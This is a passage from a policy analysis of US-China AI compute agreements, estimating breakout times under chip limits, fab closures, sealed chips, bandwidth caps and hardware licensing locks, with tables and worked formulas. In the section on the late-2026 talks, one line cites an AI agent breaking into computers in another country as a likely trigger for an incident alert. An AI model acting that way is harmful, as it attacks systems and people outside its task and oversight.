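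Monitoring chip factories would similarly make sneakout harder, because other states could see where new chips go, but the factories would keep all their capacity. If they were making AI chips for declared data centres when the breakout began, the state would have finished chips on hand and more arriving every week. If they were making only phone and car chips, the state would wait about seven months for its first new AI servers. Chip factories would at least be easier to track than centrifuge workshops, since a single EUV machine weighs 165 tons.

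Idling a fab adds time to a breakout because the state has to restart and recalibrate the machines, rehire staff, and restock chemicals and parts. There is no good precedent for restarting a leading fab after years of idleness. Six months to a year seems plausible if the plant has been maintained, but it could take much longer if the experienced engineers have retired.

Dismantling fabs adds the most time to a breakout. Judging by fabs built in Taiwan and Arizona, the state would need two to four and a half years to rebuild one, and then the usual seven months to produce servers. This estimate assumes that ASML is still making machines. If the agreement also closed the equipment makers, Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more to rebuild the industry would be a better guide.

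| Treatment of factories | Time until the first new AI servers | Other chip supply lost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored, making AI chips | up to 3 months | none |
| Monitored, making other chips | about 7 months | none |
| Idle | perhaps 13–19 months | everything the plant made |
| Dismantled, equipment makers still working | about 2.5–5 years | the same, for longer |
| Dismantled, equipment makers closed too | a decade or more | the same, and no replacement fabs |

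The economic cost of halting AI chip production depends heavily on which factories close. AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic capacity in 2025, so closing every leading fab would stop roughly seven wafers for phones, laptops and other products along with each AI wafer. China might suffer more than the United States from a disruption on that scale, since a report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks.

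Closing packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) plants would cost the rest of the economy much less, because AI already takes over 90% of their output. Closing HBM lines might even help other industries. The companies that make HBM also make ordinary memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and AI demand pushed up prices for all of them in 2025.

Dismantling packaging plants would cost a small fraction as much as dismantling fabs, but it would delay a breakout less because the plants are quicker to replace. TSMC added roughly 30,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity during 2025. At that pace, rebuilding all the capacity it had at the end of that year would take a little over two years, and some of it would be usable much earlier.

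A state might also try to do without HBM and advanced packaging. The House committee warns that Chinese designers can leave out HBM, keep the transistor count just below the legal threshold, and still obtain chips that exceed American performance limits. Such chips would be worse for training because they would spend more time waiting for data. But a state with many fabs and no packaging plants could make a lot of them, so an agreement that closed only packaging and memory plants would still need inspectors in the fabs.

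## Why the United States and China would have different breakout times

The calculations so far give any two states with the same chips the same breakout time. The United States and China don't have the same chips, and they differ in most other inputs too. The table gives a judgement on which country each input would help.

| Input | Open breakout | Sneakout |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | United States, by a wide margin | United States, slightly |
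| Chips held abroad or rented | United States | China, while nobody tracks rentals |
| Chip quality | United States | United States |
| Electricity and construction | China, if the breakout lasts years | China, slightly |
| Researchers | United States, narrowly | China |
| Unreleased models | United States | United States |
| Power over private firms | China | China |

### Chips

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Including smuggled chips would raise that to about 9%. Epoch AI also estimates that, since 2022, 72% of chips have ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, whoever owns them. A May 2025 count of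 large clusters put China's share at 15%.

Dean puts China's share at 11%, using Epoch AI's ownership data but measuring by electrical power. If that and the 5% share of computing power are both right, Chinese-owned chips use about twice as much electricity as the world average for the same amount of computing. A covert Chinese project would then need about twice the electricity and cooling of an average project with the same computing power, which would make it easier to find.

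If the world stock is 20 million H100e, about 14.4 million are in the United States and about 2 million are in China, based on the location shares. A covert project with 500,000 chips would use 25% of China's stock but only about 3.5% of the US stock, so inspectors comparing totals would notice the missing chips sooner in China. Smuggled chips are an exception, because they may never have been counted in the totals.

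Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how many. American-headquartered providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100e and, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, don't publish how much of that compute Chinese customers use. Rented chips would be nearly useless in an open breakout, because the owner can cut the customer off the same day. They could help a covert project before an agreement, while nobody is adding up the rentals.

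The United States is already trying to close this route. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November 2026 that requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule, in force from 19 November, exempts American companies.

Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese buyers can get under an American licence. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they have ordered few H200s, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least in rated speed. Epoch AI warns that rated speed may not match real performance. Software makes up part of the difference, and CSIS notes that many of DeepSeek's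 design improvements suit chips with slow connections between them.

### Electricity, people and models

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. This hardly matters in a breakout of a few weeks, because the chips already have power at their existing sites. It could matter a lot over two or three years, but China would first need new chips to use that electricity.

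The larger Chinese grid would also make a covert project's load harder to notice, and the state controls the utilities that hold the records of electricity use. An American project would be easier to hide among other data centres, because the United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Good counts of AI researchers are hard to find. The best evidence that China can staff a serious project without recruiting people back from abroad is DeepSeek, which CSIS considers the first Chinese lab to achieve breakthroughs at or near the frontier of basic AI research. Its technical team seems to have studied and trained almost entirely in China. A team with few foreign ties also has fewer people it might leak to. Researchers at American companies have more experience with the largest training runs, but many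 of them were born in China, and the companies could lose some of them if an agreement collapsed in hostility.

Released models give a rough idea of the gap in methods. CSIS judged that DeepSeek's best models in January 2025 were broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, a lag of about six months. But a breakout starts from the best model a state holds, released or not. American companies have strong unreleased models, including the one whose users told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. Chinese companies presumably have some too, but probably fewer, because they publish many of their best models. A covert project can also use a copy of an unreleased model without repeating the training.

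### Power over private firms

The chips and models that give the United States its advantage belong to companies, and the government would have to gain control of them before a breakout could begin. Friedman's July 2026 critique of Plan A, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China is much better placed to do this because it can direct firms, allocate land and power, and mobilise industry. In the United States, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and the states have a say over energy and construction.

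The Defense Production Act would help an American president, but a company could challenge an order in court, and each week of litigation would add to US breakout time. Litigation would also slow the US response if China broke out first, because the government would need the same powers then.

A covert project would widen this difference. The US government would have to keep the secret from Congress and the press, and rely on private companies whose employees can resign and talk. These would be much smaller obstacles for a Chinese project.

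### Why equal chips give unequal times

Suppose that an agreement limits each country to 500,000 H100e and that the forbidden capability takes 10^27 FLOP with the leader's methods. If the follower's methods are six months behind, and methods become three times as efficient each year, the follower needs √3 times as much compute, or about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Starting position | Work needed (FLOP) | Utilisation | Days |
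|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, with a strong unreleased model that needs only post-training | 10^26 | 10% | 23 |
| Leader, training a new model | 10^27 | 40% | 58 |
| Follower, training a new model | 1.7 × 10^27 | 40% | 101 |
| Follower, with chips that achieve half the utilisation | 1.7 × 10^27 | 20% | 202 |

The slowest case takes nearly nine times as long as the fastest, although both countries obey the same limit. The inputs are invented, apart from the six-month lag and the threefold rate. The calculation also leaves out experiments, which would probably add more time for the follower because it has more left to learn.

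A freeze at present proportions favours the leader even more. Assuming equal methods and 40% utilisation, the same 10^27 run takes the United States two days with 14.4 million chips and China 15 days with 2 million. If both then gave up 90% of their chips, the runs would take 20 and 146 days, and the American head start would grow from under two weeks to about four months. Deep proportional cuts, though meant to make everyone safer, would therefore give China more reason to worry about an American breakout.

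Whether the freeze is a bad deal for China depends on how China's share of compute would change without it. Epoch AI finds that the share owned by Chinese companies has been falling. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A government that believed this might be glad to freeze its share at 10%. Dean instead assumes, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, that China's share will rise to around 15% by 2031. On that forecast, a freeze would leave China's share a third smaller than it would otherwise be.

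### Three rules for dividing the chips

Limiting both countries to equal chip stocks is the easiest rule to explain and inspect. The United States would object that it has to give up about 12 million H100e, or 86% of its stock, to match China's 2 million, while China gives up nothing. It would also worry more about hidden chips. If both sides declare 2 million H100e, a covert stock of 500,000 adds a quarter to China's compute, but that stock is small compared with the 14.4 million the United States has now. China would probably like this rule best, though it could complain that Huawei chips do less work than Nvidia chips with the same H100e rating.

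Limits that kept the present proportions would spare the United States that sacrifice, but China would object that they made the effect of American export controls permanent by treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent. It fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the smaller share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The United States and China would also have to agree on the starting figures. China's share could be 5% or 15%, depending on what they count, and each side would argue for the measure that suited it. The United States would also complain that a count of chips misses smuggled ones.

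The remaining rule, equal breakout times, comes closest to serving the purpose of an agreement. In the example above, the follower with inefficient chips would need about 1.7 million H100e to match the leader's 58 days, and about 4.3 million to match 23 days. An American president would struggle to justify to Congress why China should have more than three times as many chips. Beijing would object too, because its allowance would shrink as its researchers caught up. Both sides would also have to show each other their methods and unreleased models to set the allowances correctly, and each would gain chips by pretending to be further behind.

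Even equal breakout times wouldn't make both countries equally safe, because each needs its rival's breakout to take longer than its own detection and response. If the United States needs nine months to detect and respond to a breakout and China needs five, equal breakout times of eight months protect only China.

### Whether China should be allowed to catch up

Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up through shared research instead of locking in the present ratio. The AI Futures Project thinks Beijing would accept because China is currently losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

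Friedman replies that access to algorithms and time to catch up are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment enforced by technology. He also doubts that China would want the tie. Its leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI with foreign inspectors. He argues that inspections can reveal a violation but can't give either side a reason to stay in the agreement as the balance of power changes.

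The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to either side, a tie 0.6, losing 0.2 and a catastrophe 0, and that the United States would win four out of five races that don't end in catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, racing is worth an average of 0.84 to the United States and 0.36 to China. China would then prefer a tie even if the race carried no risk of catastrophe, while the United States would prefer one only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 29%.

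A deal that preserves the American lead might be worth 0.8 to Washington and 0.3 to Beijing. Washington would then accept it if the chance of catastrophe without a deal were above 5%, and Beijing only if it were above 17%. These values are made up, and they assume that a deal removes the danger entirely, but they show that either this deal or a tie could work if both governments thought the risk was high enough. Friedman would presumably lower the value of a tie for Beijing because of the inspections. If that value fell below 0.36, Beijing too would accept a tie only if it thought the risk was high enough.

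American leaders don't sound very frightened of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump called it "almost completely good" but said it needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.) He has also suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would preserve the American lead, because China would always be buying an older generation.

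Chinese officials talk about cooperation in general terms. Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same week, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for international cooperation on AI governance. Neither statement covers chip numbers. Beijing has been more specific about the chip policies it opposes. Its commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November restrictions and threatened countermeasures.

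### The talks in late 2026

Friedman would begin with narrower measures, such as crisis hotlines, notifications, human control over nuclear decisions and conditional relief from export controls. The two governments have started on a few of these, but not the export relief.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, the Chinese commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington the same month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger for an alert. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would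 staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

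An incident channel could shorten response time a little, since officials would already know whom to call. It would not lengthen breakout time, because it limits neither chips nor training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

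## Setting chip limits to guarantee a minimum breakout time

The training-time formula gives the length of a run from the number of chips. Negotiators who already know how much warning they need can turn it round to find the largest number of chips to allow:

maximum chips = endpoint FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × minimum time in seconds)

An H100e running at 40% of its 990 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If the endpoint is a training run the size of Grok 4's, and others need a year to detect a breakout and respond, each country may hold

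5 × 10^26 / (1.25 × 10^22) ≈ 40,000 H100e.

| Endpoint (FLOP) | Limit for one year (H100e) | Limit for three years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (training cap in Scher and colleagues' draft) | 80 | 27 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 40,000 | 13,000 |
| 4 × 10^27 (growth trend, late 2026) | 320,000 | 107,000 |
| 2 × 10^29 (Berg and Ho's national project) | 16 million | 5.3 million |

Requiring three years of warning instead of one cuts the chip limit to a third. Moving from the smallest endpoint to the largest multiplies the limit by 200,000, so the choice of endpoint affects it far more than the warning time does.

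To get down to 40,000 H100e, the United States would have to give up 99.7% of the roughly 14.4 million on its territory, and China about 98% of its 2 million. Hidden chips would also matter more with a limit this low. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100e, is more than sixteen times the limit. If China hid all of those and declared another 40,000, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in three weeks.

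The agreement would also have to specify how to measure a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the figure used here, because it counts operations on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If a state could train in 8 bits without harming the model, 40,000 chips would finish in six months, and a one-year guarantee would allow only 20,000. The draft by Scher and colleagues closes a similar loophole in its training cap by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

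### How better methods lower the limit

As methods improve, reaching a given capability takes less computation, so the chip limit has to fall in proportion. The next table holds the one-year guarantee and the capability of Grok 4 fixed and varies only the rate of improvement. The left column uses a guess at the rate under a research ban, the middle column uses the figure in Scher and colleagues' draft, and the right column uses Epoch AI's central estimate.

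| Years into the agreement | Methods improve 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 27,000 | 13,000 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 1,500 | 190 |
| 5 | 5,300 | 165 | 5 |

At the threefold rate, if the parties left the limit at 40,000 chips for five years, the breakout time would fall from a year to a day and a half. To keep it at a year or more throughout that period without lowering the limit, they would have to start with a limit of 165 chips each.

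Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would cut a guaranteed breakout time of one year to 51 days, and they warn that there might be little sign of it beforehand.

### What the formula leaves out

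The formula covers only the final run, so on its own it underestimates breakout time. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of its research compute spending in 2024. If the final run took the same share of compute in a breakout, a one-year guarantee would allow about 420,000 H100e. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, it would allow about 180,000. Negotiators can't safely count all of that extra time, though, because a state could do many of the experiments as permitted research while still a member, then start its final run on the day it left.

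A ban on research would also lengthen breakout time, so it could allow a higher chip limit. After five years, the limit in the table is 32 times higher at the slow rate than at the threefold rate.

The formula can also greatly overestimate breakout time if a state already holds a trained model. If the state needs only post-training with a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, 40,000 H100e can do it in about 15 days, even at 10% utilisation. The formula should then count only the remaining compute, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which lowers the limit for a one-year breakout time to about 1,600 chips.

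These errors probably don't cancel out. A state can do part of the extra work before it leaves the agreement, whereas a strong existing model saves it computation on the first day. The 40,000 figure is therefore best treated as too generous for any country that has a frontier model.

### Limits on clusters and limits on countries

Scher and colleagues' draft has no national limit. It requires any cluster above 16 H100e to be in a declared, monitored facility, but a country may own as many chips as it likes in such facilities. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100e need about five years to reach the 10^24 training cap:

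10^24 / (16 × 1.25 × 10^22) = 5 years

Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which together make the chips two and a half times as fast. Under either set of assumptions, someone with a single legal, unmonitored cluster would need at least two years to build a forbidden model.

The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise, because smaller clusters are harder for inspectors to find. The drafters aren't sure that anyone could reliably locate clusters of 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Few private individuals own 16 H100s, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. The drafters say the threshold might have to be lowered to 8.

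A cluster limit does not slow an open breakout. A country with a million H100e in declared facilities would comply with the limit, yet it could pass the 10^24 training cap 42 minutes after expelling the inspectors. Under a national limit of 40,000 H100e, the same country would need a year to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. But if nobody monitored those 40,000 chips, the country could pass the cap in under 18 hours while still claiming to comply.

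The cluster limit addresses cheating by people who stay in the agreement, and the national limit addresses what happens when a state leaves. Guarding against sneakout requires both. The chips in a thousand hidden rooms, with 16 in each, could reach the training cap in two days if they worked together without losing efficiency. The draft forbids linking small clusters in this way, but inspectors would have to discover the link. A national limit would at least restrict how many chips a state could legally spread across small clusters.

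Better methods weaken the cluster limit as well. If the required computation falls threefold a year, a threshold of 16 H100e has to drop below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research because ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

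### Stopping training or letting compute grow

Their strategy therefore stops both large training runs and frontier research, and leaves only very small clusters unmonitored. This protects the thresholds but depends on a research ban that governments would find hard to enforce and many scientists would resent.

Plan A lets the monitored stock of chips grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040. Chips are easier to guard than algorithms, and having more of them lets developers use safer methods that use computation less efficiently, such as large models whose reasoning people can read. A defender of the plan, commenting under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, even if the state diverted chips very competently.

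A co-author of Plan A estimates a 95% chance of a great future with ten years of Plan A done well, 50% with ten years of crude compute caps that leave no room for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the first assumes good execution, which is much of what critics doubt. Still, the estimates explain why the plan accepts growth in chips that a simple breakout calculation would forbid.

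### The dispute over the compute overhang

Growth in total compute creates a *compute overhang*, a stock of chips that the agreement restricts but that a party could quickly turn to frontier training if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson raises this objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the scenario, total compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. On that estimate, the hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast, and the ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than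 a day in 2040.

A fivefold speed-up from ten times the compute corresponds to an exponent of 0.7, the higher of the two values tried earlier for covert projects. With an exponent of 0.5, the one-year breakout time shrinks to 37 days in 2033 and about four days in 2040. The growth rates are also uncertain. With an exponent of 0.7, the speed-up by 2040 could be between 240-fold and 1,600-fold, depending on the growth rate from 2034 to 2040.

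A reader of the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time however many chips there are. For example, if it takes a week to learn whether an experiment worked, the next attempt can't use the result until then. If a tenth of the year's work is like this, the explosion must take at least about five weeks, even with infinite compute. That seems a good reason to distrust the single-day estimate, but five weeks is still far too short for the kind of response governments have managed in the past.

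Under Plan A, both chips and banned algorithms accumulate. Companies publish their algorithms, and a joint authority decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A party that left the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once, and each year more companies and countries would have enough chips to do so.

The AI Futures Project accepts that the overhang is a serious danger. One author of its plan estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or badly degrade within ten years. The plan's main response is to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. Both sides would then rely on a smaller reserve of stored chips, divided between them roughly as chips were before the deal. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out destruction on that scale.

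If they did, the reserve would be Plan A's real chip limit, and the inverse formula would apply to it. Davidson puts the pre-deal split at 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If both countries used equally good methods, a reserve that kept the United States a year from a given endpoint would keep China ten years from it, and a reserve that kept China a year away would keep the United States about five weeks away.

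Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories at first and raise capabilities slowly through better software. He concedes that progress through chips is probably safer, because it lets developers keep models whose reasoning is readable, and because better software is more likely to leak to covert projects. He thinks secure laboratories would help with leaks, as would methods that work only at large scale or only on the legal projects' own hardware. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but he would start with software because governments could add chips later if it proved too risky. Removing chips would be harder, since owners would fight hard to keep them.

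The option argument is persuasive, but breakout time still shrinks as methods improve, even if the number of chips is fixed. If methods become three times as efficient each year, four and a half years of progress shorten a run to a given capability as much as Plan A's growth in chips does between 2030 and 2033. Davidson's version has an advantage only if the authorities can keep software progress slow, which Plan A also requires.

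Others would rely mainly on limiting compute. Someone who helped publish the scenario guesses that heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if research continued. That estimate assumes that methods improve much more slowly when researchers have fewer chips for experiments, which is plausible but untested.

### Limits that change during the agreement

If nobody can predict the rate of progress, the parties could adjust the limits as they learn more. The September 2026 essay on an Iran-style pause proposes lowering the permitted level of AI if a training method leaks.

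Under the formula, the other way to preserve the minimum breakout time is to lower the chip limit. A 20% gain in efficiency would lower a limit of 40,000 chips to about 33,000, and a jump like the transformer's would lower it to about 5,600. A leak of model weights could require a larger cut. If a state with the leaked model needed to do only the post-training described above, the limit would have to fall from 40,000 to 1,600 for everyone, since anyone might have a copy.

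Governments would be reluctant to agree to repeated cuts, only partly because of the hardware cost. At about $31,000 per H100 in 2025, the first cut, from 14.4 million chips to 40,000, would cost the United States around $450 billion in hardware. The next year's cut, to 13,000, would cost less than $1 billion, but each government would then be giving up some of its last chips based on a technical claim about an algorithm that its own experts might dispute. A state that had secretly found a better method would also have a strong reason to deny that a cut was necessary.

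The decision rules in Scher and colleagues' draft make this harder. An emergency change to the limits lasts only thirty days unless the council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto approval. Either country could therefore restore the old limits by blocking approval until the change expires.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better rule. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds everyone. But substitutes for those chemicals were available or on the way, and neither superpower depended on the chemicals for its security. The limits in the Iran deal, by contrast, were due to expire.

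Agreeing on a schedule in advance might help. The limit would fall by a set proportion every year unless the parties agreed that methods had improved more slowly than expected. A party that wanted to keep its chips would then have to produce evidence for delay, and could not block a cut by doing nothing. Some of the reduction could come from chips wearing out. If chips last three years and their ages are evenly spread, a country that buys no new ones loses a third of its original stock each year, enough to offset methods that improve 1.5 times a year. If chips last six years, it loses only a sixth, and the parties would have to remove more chips to make up the difference.

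### Designing for the short end

A chip limit based on the average estimated breakout time can fail quite often. Suppose that with 40,000 chips a breakout is equally likely to take 4, 12 or 24 months, and that other states need nine months to detect it and respond. The average is more than 13 months, but there is a one-in-three chance that the breakout takes only four and the other states respond too late. To lengthen the four-month case to nine months, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 18,000 chips, assuming that breakout time is inversely proportional to the number of chips.

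Setting the limit too high is worse than setting it too low, because countries can raise a low limit after losing some useful computing, but they may discover that a limit is too high only when someone breaks out. That is a good reason to plan for a short breakout, but planning for the worst value of every input goes too far. For example, the limit of 4,400 after two years of threefold progress falls to about 390 if the calculation instead assumes 57% utilisation, 8-bit arithmetic and sixfold progress. If each of those three assumptions had a one-in-ten chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance of all three being right would be one in a thousand.

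A better approach is to simulate breakout with all the inputs varying together, as Epoch AI did for smuggled chips, and choose a limit that gives enough warning in, say, nine cases out of ten. The simulation should count only delays that a state can't eliminate before leaving the agreement, and it should start from the best model the state might have, including a secret copy. Whether nine in ten is enough is a political decision, and the United States and China might disagree. No chip limit protects against someone discovering how to build dangerous AI on modest hardware, so the parties would have to judge that risk separately when deciding how far to restrict research.

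## Physical measures that slow a return to frontier training

A limit on chip numbers sets how fast a country could train once it left an agreement. Negotiators can gain more time by making restricted equipment slow to bring back into use, as the Iran deal did.

### What Iran put out of reach

Iran removed about 13,000 surplus centrifuges and stored them under the IAEA's seal. The formula for enrichment work implies that the 18,000 machines it had installed could have produced a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium in about three and a half months. The 5,060 it could still run would have needed almost 13 months, so removing the rest added about nine months to the breakout time. If Iran had broken the seals, reinstalling all the removed machines would have taken more than three years at the pace *Coming Up Short* assumes, about 340 a month.

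In December 2015 Iran also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. With plenty of 3.67% uranium, 5,060 centrifuges need about four and a half months to break out. With the permitted 300 kg they need about ten, so the shipment added roughly five and a half months. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said it had more than tripled a breakout time of two to three months.

The third step closed the plutonium route. The unfinished Arak reactor could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete. The one-year breakout figure covered only uranium, so this step added nothing to it. To get plutonium for a bomb, Iran would have needed to install a new vessel, run the reactor for about a year and build a plant to extract the plutonium, which would probably have taken several years. But in 2019 the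 head of Iran's atomic agency said the country had secretly bought spare tubes for the vessel.

### Sealed and scattered chips

Chips can also be stored under seals and cameras that both sides control, which requires no new technology. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a milder version. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, inspectors would switch off hardware they cannot verify and keep checking that it stays off. Chips left in their racks could restart within hours of the inspectors' departure, so most of the delay comes from removing them. Reinstalling them would take between a few weeks and four months, judging by commercial installations.

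Sealing chips delays a breakout most when it covers nearly all of them, because a country can train on the chips it keeps running while it reinstalls the rest. Suppose that a country has a million H100e, which could repeat Grok 4's training run in 15 days at 40% utilisation. If it seals half of them, the other half can finish the run in 29 days, before the sealed chips are back, so sealing adds only two weeks. If it seals 90% and reinstallation takes 90 days, the run takes about 96 days, which is 81 days longer than with no chips sealed.

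The obvious risk with storing chips is that the owner will break the seals, since the warehouse is on its own soil. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, and the same idea could work for a warehouse. Stored chips may also outlast those in use because they don't wear out from running.

Spreading chips across many sites interferes less with civilian computing, since most customers don't mind where a model runs. A violator would have to gather the chips in one place or train across slow links between sites. If slow links doubled the length of the run, the country with a million chips would need 29 days instead of 15. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together, and the delay shrinks as methods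 for training across sites improve. Spreading chips out also requires more inspectors, because there are more sites to check.

### Limits on the links between chips

Training spreads one model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Serving a model to customers takes groups of a few dozen to a few hundred well-connected chips, and the groups exchange mostly text. Limiting the bandwidth between groups can therefore slow training with little effect on serving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else.

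In a hypothetical example, 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second at four bytes each, so they send out 0.4 megabytes a second. Training a trillion-parameter model across groups of chips means sharing an update for every parameter, which is a terabyte at one byte each. Over a link limited to 0.4 megabytes a second, one exchange would take 29 days. If researchers could compress the updates a hundredfold, an exchange would take seven hours, so the limit has to be tight and somebody has to keep reviewing it. A tight limit would hurt services that handle images and video.

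A group of 128 chips can also train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation it would need about 310 years to repeat Grok 4's run but less than eight months to pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. Bandwidth limits therefore protect against very large runs much better than against small ones.

The same report rates the technique as highly feasible within a year, making it the most mature technical option. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some form of it. How to check compliance is less settled. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The device would not directly prevent a forbidden computation inside, and others would have to make sure that nobody has installed a secret transmitter.

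These limits last only while inspectors are present, because engineers can reconnect the groups after the inspectors leave. Reconnecting them might take a month if cables and switches are ready, though this is a guess. If the agreement had required the network equipment to be removed, the state would first have to obtain more. Some post-training could start sooner, since staff could carry updated weights between groups on drives.

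### Chips with locks

A restriction built into the chip might keep working after inspectors are expelled. RAND, an American research institute, studied two such designs in 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) summarises them as *offline licensing*, where a chip needs a valid licence to operate, and *fixed set*, where network restrictions stop chips from joining large clusters. RAND concluded that both were possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy.

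Under an agreement, a rival or a joint body would have to approve each licence renewal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens this shared control to distributing a veto. With 500,000 H100e and a fresh 30-day licence, a state could finish a run the size of Grok 4's with a day to spare. Even a one-day licence would allow 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit on operations is safer than a limit on time, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-proof caps on FLOP in its plan for a global "pause button". Frequent renewals are also risky, because a diplomatic quarrel or a software fault could switch off hospitals' and banks' AI services.

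*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares ways to build the meter. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100 in total, but they are all exposed on its surface. Another adapts the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest because engineers designed the counters to find faults.

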